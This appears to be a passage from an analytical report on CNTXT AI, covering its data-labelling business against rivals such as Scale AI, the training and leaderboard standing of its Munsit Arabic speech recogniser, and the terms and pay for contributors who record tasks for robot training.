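If CNTXT AI also paid out two-thirds of its revenue to contributors, it would keep about $100 million of the $300 million committed, over the life of the contracts. Contributors in lower-wage countries may cost it less. It could also raise its margin by selling the same recordings several times, since micro1 earns a gross margin of 80% to 90% on ready-made data.

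If CNTXT AI earned the whole $300 million in one year, its revenue would be close to Mercor's for 2025, which works out at about $360 million. Spread evenly over three years, the same sum would be $100 million a year, less than the $125 million annualised rate that Sacra estimates for micro1 at the end of 2025.

The competitors are also moving into CNTXT AI's other markets. Scale AI said in *Scale's Next Era* (2026) that it delivered more than 150,000 hours of data for robotics and other physical AI in 2025, and that the Middle East was its fastest-growing region.

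### What Scale AI's customers did after the Meta deal

In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta's rivals had been giving Scale AI proprietary data and unreleased products to work on, and feared Meta would learn what they were building.

Within days of the news, Scale AI's largest customer, Google, was planning to leave. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale AI in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million in revenue, and had intended to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also pulling back, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave. Reuters reported that the structure of data-labelling contracts would let Google leave quickly, which suggests that customers in this industry can often leave easily.

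OpenAI had more than one reason for leaving Scale AI. Its finance chief said just after the Meta deal that OpenAI would keep working with Scale AI, but days later the company confirmed it was phasing the work out. A spokesperson said OpenAI had begun to do so before Meta invested, because it needed more specialised data than Scale AI could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Google had also been trying for over a year to spread its orders among more suppliers.

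Competitors benefited at once. Handshake, which supplies academic experts, said demand for its services had tripled overnight. Scale AI reportedly cut 14% of its staff about a month after the deal.

Yet the company's revenue grew by roughly 15% in 2025. Scale AI says that its data business had its best results in the second half of the year, after the deal, and became profitable. It also says it won "over $1B in new business", which measures agreed sales, not revenue. It is unclear from the total how much of its work for AI labs Scale AI kept, because it was also selling more finished applications to companies and governments, and Meta was a customer as well as an owner. In July 2026, when it named a new chief executive, Scale AI (2026) said that many of the major labs still used its data. In December it laid off dozens of people from the team that serves them.

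Scale AI survived losing Google as a customer, though a smaller supplier without Scale's government contracts might have fared worse. Scale grew far more slowly than Mercor in a fast-growing market, so it almost certainly lost market share.

### Is CNTXT AI neutral?

CNTXT AI calls itself neutral because no AI lab owns it, but that alone does not prove it is neutral. Meta took a large minority stake in Scale AI, and customers left because a rival might see their plans. No large American lab is known to hold shares in CNTXT AI, which is probably what Google or OpenAI would care about most.

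AI71, an AI developer, has been both a client of CNTXT AI and an investor in it, as Meta was with Scale AI. Middle East AI News' *CNTXT AI raises $60 million to deploy sovereign AI globally* praises AI71's "depth of conviction that goes beyond financial participation", but a competing lab might see that closeness as a concern.

The parallel is limited because AI71 co-led a $60 million round with another investor, so it probably holds much less than 49%, and it threatens OpenAI far less than Meta does. CNTXT AI could settle much of the question by publishing the size of the stake and saying whether AI71 has a board seat or any access to client work. Until then, it is fair to call the company "independent of the big American labs", but "neutral" is too strong.

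Besides ownership, American clients may care about a supplier's security and whether it sells to Chinese developers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Some people in the industry have criticised suppliers for selling the same data to Chinese developers, and micro1's founder has publicly said that his company does not. Abu Sheikh told EnterpriseAM that he finds China "also interesting" as a market, which could cause problems with American clients for the Milpitas office.

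### Are 90% of the data clients in Silicon Valley?

Abu Sheikh's claim is plausible because few companies buy this kind of data. The Information, citing financial documents, reported that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models. But Abu Sheikh's figure, which he gave in an interview, is a share of clients, not revenue. If nine clients were small robotics labs in California and the tenth was a hyperscaler in Seattle, 90% of clients would be Californian even if the hyperscaler paid nearly all the money.

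Abu Sheikh said that most of these Silicon Valley clients were hyperscalers and robotics labs, but Amazon and Microsoft are based in the Seattle area, and only a handful of companies of that size are based in the Valley. He may be counting local offices, or using "Silicon Valley" loosely to mean the American technology industry. Otherwise, most of the Valley clients must be robotics labs and smaller developers.

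If AI71 and the Technology Innovation Institute still buy data from CNTXT AI and are its only data clients outside Silicon Valley, they make up the remaining 10% of its data clients. The company would then have about 20 data clients, 18 of them in Silicon Valley, and more if it has other clients elsewhere. The $300 million would average $15 million per client across 20 clients. That is a large order for a young robotics lab, so a few hyperscalers probably account for most of the total. Scale AI could absorb the loss of a customer that brought in 17% of its revenue. CNTXT AI has not said what share its largest customer represents.

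## How Munsit learns Arabic speech, and how to check its ranking

Outsiders can examine Munsit more closely than any other CNTXT AI product. The company's researchers published a training method and test results in 2025, and most of the tests used public recordings. CNTXT AI has published much less about the 2026 version, which it says ranks first on the Arabic leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, data and test results.

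### Why Arabic is hard to transcribe

Arabic speakers write in Modern Standard Arabic and hear it on the news, but in daily life they speak a regional dialect. The standard is nobody's mother tongue (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026, *ALMIEYAR*). The dialects differ from it and from each other in vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar, and speakers of some dialects can't understand speakers of others. Cohere (2026), an AI developer with its own Arabic speech model, counts roughly 30 varieties of Arabic, with three major dialect groups in Saudi Arabia alone.

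The dialects also have no fixed spelling. A Lebanese speaker says *ktir* for "a lot", and a transcriber can write it as it sounds (كتير) or as the standard word (كثير). Readers understand either, but a scoring program given one spelling counts the other as a mistake. Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) found in *Sada-ASR* that their recogniser made this one substitution 265 times in five hours of Lebanese speech. They work for EchoNova AI, a Dubai company whose recogniser competes with Munsit.

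Many Arabic speakers switch into English mid-sentence, especially at work. Written Arabic also normally leaves out short vowels, so the same letters can stand for several spoken words.

Transcribed recordings could teach a model to cope with all this, but most of the public ones are in formal Arabic. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) catalogued 31 transcribed collections. The five largest together contain about 5,350 hours, mainly standard Arabic from broadcasts and YouTube, along with Quran recitation. The largest dialect collection, from Saudi broadcasts, has 438 hours. After that the amounts fall quickly, to 98 hours of Gulf telephone calls, 54 hours of Moroccan Arabic and fewer than five hours in a collection of Yemeni conversations.

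### From 30,000 hours of audio to 15,000

CNTXT AI got around the shortage by having machines write the transcripts. Researchers use the term "weak labels" for machine-produced labels that nobody checks. *Advancing Arabic Speech Recognition Through Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Learning* (Salhab, Elghitany et al., 2025) describes the process. All six authors worked for the company, including Mohammad and Hasan Abu Sheikh. Paying people to transcribe thousands of hours is slow and expensive, but using unchecked transcripts is a surprising choice for a company whose largest business is selling data that people have checked.

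The team started with about 30,000 hours of the company's own audio, in standard Arabic and various dialects. Software found the stretches that contained speech and cut them into segments of up to five seconds. It discarded segments with poor sound or people talking over each other. Because the segments are short, one bad moment removes only a few seconds of usable audio.

Several speech recognisers then transcribed each segment separately. In the first round these were a proprietary system, NVIDIA's FastConformer and OpenAI's Whisper. The software dropped the segment if the transcripts differed too much on average, and otherwise kept the transcript closest to the others.

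The software measured closeness by Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It added up each transcript's distances to the others and kept the transcript with the smallest sum. Suppose recognisers A and B differ by 1 edit, A and C by 3, and B and C by 2:

| Transcript | Distances to the other two | Sum |
|---|---|---|
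| A | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 + 2 | 5 |

The software keeps B. It doesn't need a correct transcript to do this, which is why the method is so cheap, but B may still be wrong. Two recognisers trained on formal news broadcasts may both write a Lebanese word in its standard Arabic form and outvote a third that transcribed it correctly.

Next, a language model checked the chosen transcript. A language model estimates how likely each word is, given the words around it or before it. The usual summary of those estimates is called perplexity:

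perplexity = e^(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gives each word

A transcript's perplexity is 10 if the language model gives every word a 1 in 10 chance, and 1,000 if it gives every word a 1 in 1,000 chance, in which case the transcript is probably garbled. The software threw out segments with perplexity above a cut-off, which can remove nonsense that several recognisers happened to agree on. It may also remove good dialect transcripts if the language model learned mainly from formal text. Salhab and colleagues did not report how much of the remaining audio was in dialect.

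Finally, the software joined neighbouring segments into clips of up to 15 seconds to give the training data longer stretches of speech. About 15,000 hours remained, half of what the team started with.

The team had to decide how strict to make all these cut-offs. It tried different settings on recordings that already had reliable transcripts, from a public collection of YouTube speech called MASC, and looked for the highest value of this score:

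score = share of audio kept − word error rate of the machine transcripts

In a made-up example, strict settings that keep 50% of the audio with a 15% error rate score 0.35. Looser settings that keep 70% with a 25% error rate score 0.45, so the team would choose those. In the formula, one more percentage point of audio offsets one more point of error, so settings that produce quite noisy labels can score higher if they keep enough extra audio.

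### Why the team dropped Whisper

The team ran the process twice. It stopped using Whisper after the first round because Whisper tended to hallucinate, or write words that nobody had spoken. A hallucinated transcript usually differs greatly from the other two, so it raises the average disagreement and can make the software discard a clear segment.

EchoNova's researchers later saw a similar fault. In their test of 53,597 clips, 131 of Whisper's transcripts were over 50 words long and more than five times as long as the correct ones. Their own system produced no such transcripts.

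Without Whisper, the team would have had only two recognisers, and the selection rule can't choose between two transcripts because each is equally far from the other. But the published procedure also trains a new recogniser on each round's labels and adds it to the group, which brings the number back to three. This is risky because a model that helps label its own training data can repeat its earlier mistakes.

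### A small model

The resulting model has about 121 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard* (Wang, Alhmoud and Alqurishi, 2024) lists OpenAI's large Whisper models at about 1.55 billion.

Munsit's model is a Conformer, a common design for speech recognition. Each of the model's 18 layers uses convolution to detect short patterns, such as a single consonant, and self-attention to relate sounds that are far apart in a sentence. The model's input is a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. For each small slice of time, the model gives a probability to each of 1,024 word fragments and to a blank. Software then merges repeated fragments and removes the blanks to produce the text.

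This technique, called connectionist temporal classification, lets developers train on a clip and its transcript without marking when each word begins, which suits machine-made transcripts. Its weakness is that when it predicts each slice, it doesn't use its predictions for the others. The team used word fragments instead of single letters partly to make up for this.

A model of this size needs little computing power, which may help explain how the company could later put one on phones. In May 2026 CNTXT AI launched Munsit Edge, which it says transcribes speech on an ordinary iPhone with a delay of about 150 milliseconds and no internet connection.

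### How to count the errors

Developers usually compare speech recognisers by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Suppose a caller says "please block my new card today" and the transcript reads "please block my car today now". One word is wrong ("car"), one is missing ("new") and one is extra ("now"). That makes three errors in six spoken words, an error rate of 50%. The rate can go above 100% if a system adds enough words.

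Word error rate counts every word equally, so missing "not" raises the rate no more than missing "please". A usable transcript can also have a high error rate. In one of Cohere's examples, a Gulf speaker asks how to submit a request for annual leave. Whisper turned much of the dialect into standard Arabic and scored 51.2%, although it kept most of the meaning. Cohere's own model kept the dialect and scored 5.9%. Cohere chose the example to promote its product, but it illustrates the problem well.

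Character error rate applies the same formula to letters instead of words. It penalizes spelling differences less, because one wrong letter counts as a single letter error rather than making the whole word wrong. Several researchers in this field therefore report both rates.

Before counting errors, the scoring software standardizes both texts. Wang and colleagues' leaderboard rules remove punctuation and vowel marks, treat several variants of a letter as one, and convert Eastern Arabic numerals to Western ones. Two tests with different rules can give different error rates for the same transcript.

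### What Munsit achieved in 2025

Salhab and colleagues tested the model on six public sets of recordings. Its average word error rate was 26.68%. The best open model in their comparison, an NVIDIA Conformer, averaged 34.74%.

This was a real advance. The NVIDIA model has the same basic design and almost the same number of parameters as Munsit, but it learned from about 3,600 hours of labelled Arabic, so most of the improvement probably came from Munsit's extra data, even though machines had written the labels. NVIDIA also offers a language model that corrects its recogniser's output and lowers its average error rate from 34.74% to 32.91%. Munsit had no such help in the test, so 34.74% is the fairer comparison, but an NVIDIA customer could have had the lower rate.

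Munsit's lead varied across test sets. It cut the error rate on SADA, a set of mostly Saudi broadcasts, from 47.26% to 27.71%, which accounts for about 40% of its total lead. On Common Voice, where volunteers read sentences aloud, the two models had almost the same error rate. Munsit was also the best system on Casablanca, a collection of speech in eight dialects, but its error rate there was 60.04%, too high for a transcript of everyday conversation to be of much use to a bank.

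The paper's results don't include NVIDIA's FastConformer, which helped generate Munsit's training labels, so readers can't tell how much Munsit improved on that model.

Later in 2025 Munsit won the NADI competition, which compared speech recognisers on eight dialects. This is stronger evidence than the company's own tests, because entrants received recordings without transcripts and submitted their results for scoring. *Munsit at NADI 2025 Shared Task 2* (Salhab, Abusheikh and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's entry.

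For the competition, the team trained the model in a second stage. They used the 3,000 hours with the most reliable machine labels, leaving out news programmes, which are mostly in standard Arabic. They also added the competition's official training recordings, from the Casablanca collection, and made altered copies to increase their number. The official recordings came with high-quality transcripts, which the first stage had lacked.

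Munsit's average error rate was 35.69%, against 38.54% for the runner-up:

| Dialect | Munsit | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Jordanian | 20.68% | 28.03% |
| Egyptian | 20.89% | 26.83% |
| Palestinian | 22.28% | 27.36% |
| Emirati | 22.67% | 29.35% |
| Moroccan | 41.72% | 38.27% |
| Yemeni | 44.62% | 46.63% |
| Algerian | 53.62% | 53.73% |
| Mauritanian | 59.03% | 58.11% |
| Average | 35.69% | 38.54% |

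Munsit's lead came mostly from the Gulf, Egypt and the Levant, where CNTXT AI has most of its named customers. It lost to the runner-up in Moroccan and Mauritanian Arabic. The results list only six entrants, by username, so it is hard to know how strong the field was.

The NADI result is also much better than the first model's 60.04% on Casablanca, though the two tests may not use the same recordings, so this is not a clean comparison. Still, the most likely explanation for such a large drop is that the model learned from good transcripts how people in each country write their dialect, which it can't reliably learn from unchecked machine labels.

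### Is Munsit first on the leaderboard?

Elm, a Saudi technology company, created the best-known Arabic automatic speech recognition (ASR) leaderboard in 2024 to compare open-source models. Hugging Face hosts the leaderboard but doesn't run it. Hugging Face's paper *Open ASR Leaderboard* describes it as one of several "community-driven" lists.

According to Khaled and colleagues, Audar-ASR-V1-Turbo, not Munsit, led Elm's leaderboard on 10 October 2026, ten days before CNTXT AI's announcement. Its average error rate was 23.17%. In July, Cohere had reported 25.87%, which it called the lowest of any open-source model on the list. The only average Khaled and colleagues give for Munsit is the 26.68% from 2025, which they take from CNTXT AI's paper.

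The table shows how the four systems did on each of Elm's test sets.

| Test set | Contents | NVIDIA Conformer | Munsit, 2025 | Cohere, July 2026 | Audar, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADA | Mostly Saudi broadcasts | 47.26% | 27.71% | 37.47% | 28.92% |
| Common Voice | Sentences read aloud | 10.60% | 10.42% | 5.82% | 8.09% |
| MASC, clean | YouTube | 24.12% | 21.74% | 19.60% | 16.73% |
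| MASC, noisy | YouTube | 35.64% | 28.08% | 27.07% | 27.19% |
| Casablanca | Eight dialects | 71.13% | 60.04% | 49.71% | 47.02% |
| MGB-2 | Television, mostly standard Arabic | 19.69% | 12.10% | 15.54% | 11.08% |
| Average | | 34.74% | 26.68% | 25.87% | 23.17% |

Cohere's announcement lists 15.54% for both the clean MASC set and MGB-2. The MASC figure looks like a copying error, because only the 19.60% in Khaled and colleagues' table is consistent with the stated average.

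Munsit's 2025 model still has the lowest error rate of the four on SADA. Casablanca alone accounts for more than 60% of its gap to Audar.

Munsit does not seem to have been on Elm Research Center's *Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard* in 2025 either. A copy of the leaderboard's code, with updates up to November 2025, contains 27 entries but no Munsit. The best average at that point was 28.32%, so Munsit would have led if Elm had included it. Munsit was probably absent because the leaderboard is for open-source models and Munsit is a commercial product. The Hugging Face profile of Mahmoud Salhab, the first author of both Munsit papers, lists no public models.

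#### Which leaderboard the company means

CNTXT AI may have meant a different list. Its product page, *Introducing Munsit*, has a link labelled "View the Hugging Face Leaderboard", which doesn't give the list's name.

There is more than one candidate leaderboard. Salhab maintains a copy of Elm's leaderboard on Hugging Face, called *open_universal_arabic_asr_leaderboard_all*, and last edited its main file in about March 2026. Munsit entered NADI under the same username that hosts this copy, msalhab96. The Qatari institute QCRI also publishes an *ASR Leaderboard* on Hugging Face, which covers Arabic and English and has its own rules for tidying up the text.

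The existence of Salhab's copy does not prove that the company meant it. People copy leaderboards for ordinary reasons, such as adding commercial systems that the original excludes. If the company did mean this copy, first place there would be weaker evidence than first place on Elm's list, even if every number were correct, because a developer of one of the competing systems would be choosing which rivals and versions to include.

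#### Whether a newer Munsit has a score

It is also unclear whether anyone has tested the current Munsit on the six sets. The closest available newer figure is the "around 24%" the company gave for Munsit Edge in May 2026, when it said accuracy was the same on phones and in the cloud. The company did not name the test recordings. It listed Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and standard Arabic, and speech mixed with English, but none of the North African dialects on which Munsit did worst at NADI. On Elm's tests, an average of 24% would have beaten Cohere in July but not Audar in October.

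First place is still plausible for a newer version. If Munsit kept its 2025 results on the other five sets and matched its NADI average of 35.69% on Casablanca, its overall average would be 22.62%, slightly better than Audar's. A newer version might not reach that average, because extra training on one kind of speech can make a model worse on others, and the NADI recordings may have been easier. But the published 26.68% could be well out of date, and Elm could also have added a new entry in the ten days before the announcement.

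The company could settle the matter by giving the name of the leaderboard, the version of Munsit and the date of the test.

#### Two cautions about the comparison

Elm changed its scoring on 27 July 2026. It fixed a fault in how it removed punctuation, stopped counting extra spaces, and changed how it treats the Arabic word for "and", a single letter that writers attach to the next word. If a recogniser left a space after that letter, the old rules could count one wrong word and one added word, while the new rules count no error.

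Elm did not re-score the older entries, and Khaled and colleagues could not tell which rules applied to Audar's figure. Some of Audar's 3.5-point lead over the 2025 Munsit may therefore come from the change in scoring. The change can't explain Cohere's smaller lead, since Cohere published its figure three weeks earlier. The old fault may also have inflated the error rates of commercial services from ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Microsoft, which averaged between 40% and 46% in Munsit's 2025 comparison, because such services usually punctuate their transcripts.

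Khaled and colleagues work for a competitor, which is a second reason for caution. They ran their private test themselves and reported that their own system, Sada-ASR, came first. They did not include Munsit among the 12 systems, so the test provides no evidence about it. Their conflict of interest matters less for the leaderboard, where they were reporting another rival's public entry.

### What first place would tell a customer

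An undisputed first place on Elm's list would not show that Munsit is the most accurate Arabic recogniser, because the list omits some systems. Khaled and colleagues collected published averages on the same six sets for systems outside the list, including 22.85% for Jais-ASR and 20.92% for Falcon-ASR. They measured 17.17% for their own system under the current scoring. They warn that these figures are only roughly comparable.

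The Falcon-ASR figure appeared on 7 October, 13 days before CNTXT AI's announcement. The name suggests the system comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon language models. If so, one of the regional institutions CNTXT AI credited in October had already published a lower error rate than any known for Munsit.

Rankings also vary widely between sets of recordings. EchoNova's private test used 120 hours of speech in standard Arabic and eight dialects. Audar, the leader on Elm's list, came eighth of 12. Cohere's model came last with 29.11%, behind Whisper with 26.57%, although it had beaten Whisper by 11 points on the public sets. Microsoft, ElevenLabs, Google and OpenAI all beat Audar with systems that are not on Elm's list of open-source models.

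Ghahroodi and colleagues found another reversal in September 2026. They made new recordings in 17 dialects, which no developer could have used for training, and tested 12 systems on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe had the lowest error rate, about 35%, and Whisper's was 49.5%. In the Munsit team's 2025 comparison, Whisper had beaten GPT-4o-transcribe by eight points. Munsit was not in this test either.

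One reason for the reversals is that developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, even unintentionally. Another is the mix of speech. Standard Arabic made up 42% of the audio in EchoNova's test, so a system that did well on standard Arabic but poorly on dialects could still get a good overall score. Sada-ASR had an error rate of 5.61% on standard Arabic and 24.96% on Lebanese, which is the more relevant figure for a customer with a call centre in Beirut.

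Customers can now run their own fairly good check. EchoNova has released about 20 hours of its test, with transcripts and scoring code, for research and evaluation. Anyone with access to Munsit could run it on those 8,925 clips and compare its results with those of the other systems. A better test for a bank or ministry would be a few hundred of its own calls, transcribed by people who speak the callers' dialect.

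Word error rates can't support the broader claim in MEA Tech Watch's *CNTXT AI launches Munsit, the world’s most accurate Arabic voice AI*, because Munsit also generates speech, which needs a different kind of test. In April 2026 CNTXT AI reported that 93% of listeners in a blind test preferred its Emirati voice to those of leading global models. That result measures how natural the voice sounds to people, and the company reported it only for the Emirati dialect.

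### What the training totals cover

The company's figures for training audio have grown from 30,000 hours to 110,000, but the two may not measure the same thing.

| Hours | Year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2025 | Audio the company had before filtering |
| 15,000 | 2025 | Machine-labelled audio used to train the first speech recogniser |
| 3,000 | 2025 | The most reliable part of the 15,000, used again for the NADI entry |
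| More than 110,000 | 2026 | Audio for the Munsit models, with no public breakdown |

The product page says the company trained Munsit on 30,000 hours of speech. According to the paper by its own researchers, the software discarded half of that before training, so Munsit was trained on 15,000 hours.

The newer total, 110,000 hours, is harder to interpret because Munsit is a family of models. It includes Faseeh, which generates speech, according to GCC Business News' *CNTXT AI upgrades Munsit Arabic voice AI platform*. EnterpriseAM's *CNTXT AI opens US office to bring robots back to Gulf* (2026) and Entrepreneur Middle East both apply the total to Munsit as if it were a single model. Some of the hours may have been used to train Faseeh, which would do little to make transcripts more accurate.

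The company has not said whether it counted the hours before or after filtering, or how many hours humans transcribed. If the total is raw audio for speech recognition and the company again discarded half, about 55,000 hours would remain, still more than three times the 2025 amount.

More audio tends to help. Wang and colleagues found that the models near the top of their first leaderboard had generally trained on more labelled Arabic. Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of audio, but only 739 of those hours were labelled Arabic, and it ranked below an NVIDIA model with 3,600 hours of labelled Arabic. Munsit's own results suggest that the kind of audio matters too. It had a 60% error rate on Casablanca after training on the 15,000 hours of machine-labelled speech, and did far better at NADI after training on a much smaller set that included reliable dialect transcripts.

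## How people's work is recorded for robots, and on what terms

Speech recognisers can learn from existing broadcasts and phone calls, but nobody has a comparable archive of hands folding towels or packing boxes. Robotics labs therefore pay CNTXT AI and its competitors to have people record such tasks.

### Four ways to record a task

The cheapest way to record people's work requires only a phone. CNTXT AI's app, KLKT, pays contributors to strap a phone to their heads and film household tasks as they do them. The industry calls this footage egocentric video because it shows the task from the point of view of the person doing it. The oldest phones listed in CNTXT's *Get paid for everyday tasks, from your phone* are the iPhone 11, Pixel 6 and Galaxy S21, which came out between 2019 and 2021.

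The viewpoint matters because a humanoid robot usually has cameras in its head and sees its own hands from roughly the same angle. A SiliconANGLE article about Ropedia's rival head-worn recorder quoted a comparison of learning from other angles to learning to drive from the back seat.

Phone video shows a towel creasing but not how hard the fingers press. It usually doesn't measure depth directly, and the back of the hand often hides the fingertips.

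CNTXT AI has also developed its own device, KPTUR, which people wear on the head and wrist. According to Al Bayan, it records how people move, handle objects and complete physical tasks. The company has not listed KPTUR's sensors, but a research prototype gives some idea of what a wristband can add. The band in *WACU* (Patsch, Goter and colleagues, 2025) captures video, sound and motion from the wrist. A camera there may still see the fingers when a towel blocks the view from the head.

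Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation, so they keep working when no camera can see the hand. They are bad at tracking its position for long, because software has to calculate position from acceleration and small errors build up:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared in measured acceleration makes the hand's estimated position wrong by 2.5 centimetres after one second and 2.5 metres after ten. Developers therefore combine the sensors with a camera, which corrects the estimate whenever the hand comes back into view.

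The third method is motion capture. At CNTXT AI's planned Dubai site, trained workers will wear suits with motion sensors while they do household and workplace tasks, according to The National. The suits record how the shoulders, back and knees move, which is data that a walking robot needs and a head camera mostly misses. They don't record the objects being handled, such as a towel. Software also has to adapt the movements to a robot with different arm lengths and joints that bend differently.

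In teleoperation, a person steers a robot remotely while the robot logs its joint positions and the commands it receives. This data is usually the most directly usable because it doesn't have to be converted from human movements to robot movements. Collecting it is slow and expensive, since each operator needs a robot and does tasks such as folding a towel more clumsily through it than by hand. Al Bayan describes CNTXT AI's motion capture and teleoperation technology as still in development.

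Measuring touch takes more equipment. Human Archive, an American start-up, adds tactile gloves, depth cameras and wrist cameras to record force as well as movement, according to Trend Hunter's *Egocentric Data Capture Devices*. It has deployed more than 1,000 headsets but just over 50 of its sensor devices, which suggests that detailed recording is much harder to scale up. CNTXT AI's app terms also allow for electromyography, which measures electrical activity in the muscles and roughly indicates effort.

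### From a contributor's home to a robotics lab

To film themselves doing a task such as folding towels for KLKT, people must be at least 18 and live in a country that CNTXT has approved. Under CNTXT's *KLKT App — Terms and Conditions*, which took effect in July 2026, they accept the terms by using the app. The company asks for separate, explicit consent only if a task needs their voice.

She then has to put letters, screens and identity documents out of sight. The terms forbid her to film anyone else or show a face, including her own, so a mirror can spoil a recording. If another adult might appear, she has to get that person's consent through a release form in the app. She may not film children under any circumstances.

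After she uploads the video, software checks it and then people review it. The company can reject a recording for blur, bad lighting, the wrong camera angle, hidden hands, an unfinished task or duplication. It can also reject one if the video and sensor readings have fallen out of sync. If a hand is moving at 50 centimetres a second, a delay of a tenth of a second puts the sensor reading 5 centimetres from where the hand appears in the video.

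Checking footage during filming is kinder to contributors than checking it afterwards. Objectways, an AI data company with offices in India and the US, uses an app that sounds a "hands not detected" alert while the person is still recording, according to *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*, a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Straits Times. CNTXT AI has not said whether KLKT does the same.

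Annotators then usually divide an accepted recording into actions, such as picking up a corner and making the first fold. They also name the objects and note whether the task succeeded. CNTXT AI has not published its labelling rules for recordings.

#### What the lab receives

Al Bayan names two delivery formats, LeRobot and RLDS. Both divide data into episodes, each covering one attempt at a task, and divide each episode into time steps. At 30 frames a second, a four-minute episode has 7,200 steps.

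Researchers at Google created RLDS (Reinforcement Learning Datasets). Each step of an RLDS episode can hold an observation (what the sensors recorded), an action, a reward and markers for the beginning and end of the episode. LeRobot, from Hugging Face, stores pictures in video files and joint positions, actions and times in tables. Other files describe the tasks, the frame rate and the sensors.

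A shared format saves the lab from writing new software for every supplier, but it can't supply missing information. The same fields contain quite different things depending on how the recording began:

| Field | Robot under teleoperation | Person with a phone on the head |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | From the robot's cameras | From the phone |
| Position | Joint angles the robot measured | Hand position that software estimated from the video |
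| Action | Command the operator sent | None, unless software derives one from the next movement |
| Task | "Fold the towel" | "Fold the towel" |

Software can derive an action by comparing neighbouring frames. If it estimates that the hand is 31.0 centimetres from the table's edge in one frame and 31.4 in the next, it records the action as "move 0.4 centimetres". Any error in either estimate becomes part of the instruction the robot learns, though the data may still be good enough to improve the robot.

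The variety of the recordings matters as well as their accuracy, because robots trained on a narrow set have difficulty in new conditions. Objectways changes the wallpaper in its mock apartments after several thousand hours of filming. CNTXT AI calls the problem "diversity collapse" and has applied for a US patent on a method for dealing with it, though a patent application is not evidence that the method works.

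### How much recording the company can do

Al Bayan reports that CNTXT's 100,000 or more contributors use KLKT to record work in manufacturing, hospitality, logistics and healthcare. But the two tasks CNTXT advertises on the app's page are filming everyday activities at home and photographing handwritten Arabic documents, so some contributors may never have filmed anything. The company has not said how many have had a recording accepted, which would be a more useful number.

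Al Bayan gives the planned investment as a firm $50 million (AED 183 million), while The National says "up to" $50 million for hardware, distribution and facilities. Neither gives a timetable or says where the money will come from. The plan would use five-sixths of the June funding round unless customers or new investors pay for part of it.

The 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres) planned in Dubai and Abu Dhabi is less than half the size of a football pitch. That is enough for mock kitchens, motion capture and some robots, but it could hold only a small fraction of the network, so most of the recordings would have to come from people's homes and workplaces.

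Al Bayan describes the Dubai and Abu Dhabi sites as still being set up, so when the company said in October that it owned robot-training facilities, it probably did not mean working sites in those cities. The first of these and the Amman site, which is to film first-person video around the clock, were both due to start work in November. No report seems to have confirmed by early December that either had opened, and the planned site in India has no published opening date.

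### What contributors earn

KLKT pays in US dollars for each accepted hour of video. The rate varies by project, and CNTXT does not publish it. CNTXT describes the work as extra income and "not a full salary". The competitor micro1 also pays only for approved recordings, every two weeks, and its *Get paid to record tasks you already do everyday* gives no rate.

The best available comparison for KLKT's pay is from India, where Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife in Chennai, told AFP that Objectways pays her 250 rupees (between $2 and $3) for an hour of video. KLKT may pay more, particularly in richer countries. Contributors are unlikely to publish its rates, because the terms require them to keep pricing and task instructions confidential.

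The terms are harsher than the promotional page. The page lists faults such as blurry photos as the common reasons for rejection, and CNTXT assures contributors there that they "will be fine" if they read the instructions. Under the terms, CNTXT can also decline a good recording because it already has enough of that kind, and a contributor cannot prevent this.

The page also promises "no minimum-balance games", but the terms allow the company to set a minimum payout. The company agrees to pay within five days of accepting a recording but sets no deadline for deciding whether to accept it. It can reverse a payment if it later finds the work incomplete or non-compliant. If it closes an account, it may choose whether to pay for work it has already accepted.

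All this affects what an hour of work is worth:

real hourly pay = rate per accepted hour × accepted hours / hours worked

Rani N., who works in an Objectways studio, records about 90 four-minute videos a day, or six hours of footage. AFP did not report how Objectways pays her. Suppose someone produced the same footage in an eight-hour day, at Sriramyachandra's rate but under KLKT's rules:

| Share accepted | Pay for the day | Real hourly pay |
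|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,500 rupees | 188 rupees |
| 80% | 1,200 rupees | 150 rupees |
| 50% | 750 rupees | 94 rupees |

Even if no footage is rejected, the time spent setting up and uploading lowers a contributor's effective pay to three quarters of the advertised rate. If half the footage is rejected, it falls below 40%. Contributors also pay for their own phones, internet connections and electricity unless the company has agreed otherwise in writing.

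At the Indian rate, CNTXT AI would pay contributors $2 million to $3 million for a million accepted hours. It would also have to pay for review, labelling and software, and nobody outside the company knows what labs pay for an hour. But if they pay around $20, contributors would receive a much smaller share of revenue than the two-thirds that Mercor pays its specialists. CNTXT AI can also sell a recording repeatedly after paying the contributor once.

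### Is the data lawful to use?

Abu Sheikh's selling point is that buyers may legally use the company's data. His case is good on copyright. Once the company accepts a recording, the contributor transfers all rights in it and promises that it infringes nobody else's. A lab that trains on videos copied from the web has no such agreement with the people who made them. In its privacy policy, CNTXT cites Clause 9 of the terms for this transfer, but that clause covers equipment, and the transfer is in Clause 10.

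The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) bans the processing of personal data without the person's consent, with some exceptions. These include medical care, public interest and processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person. The law also exempts any other cases set out in its executive regulations.

CNTXT's *KLKT App — Privacy Policy* cites the company's contract with contributors as the legal ground for using their recordings for the purpose they submitted them for, and "legitimate interests" as the ground for selling or licensing the recordings to clients. European law recognises legitimate interests, under which a company weighs its own interests against those of the people in the data, but the UAE law doesn't list it as a ground.

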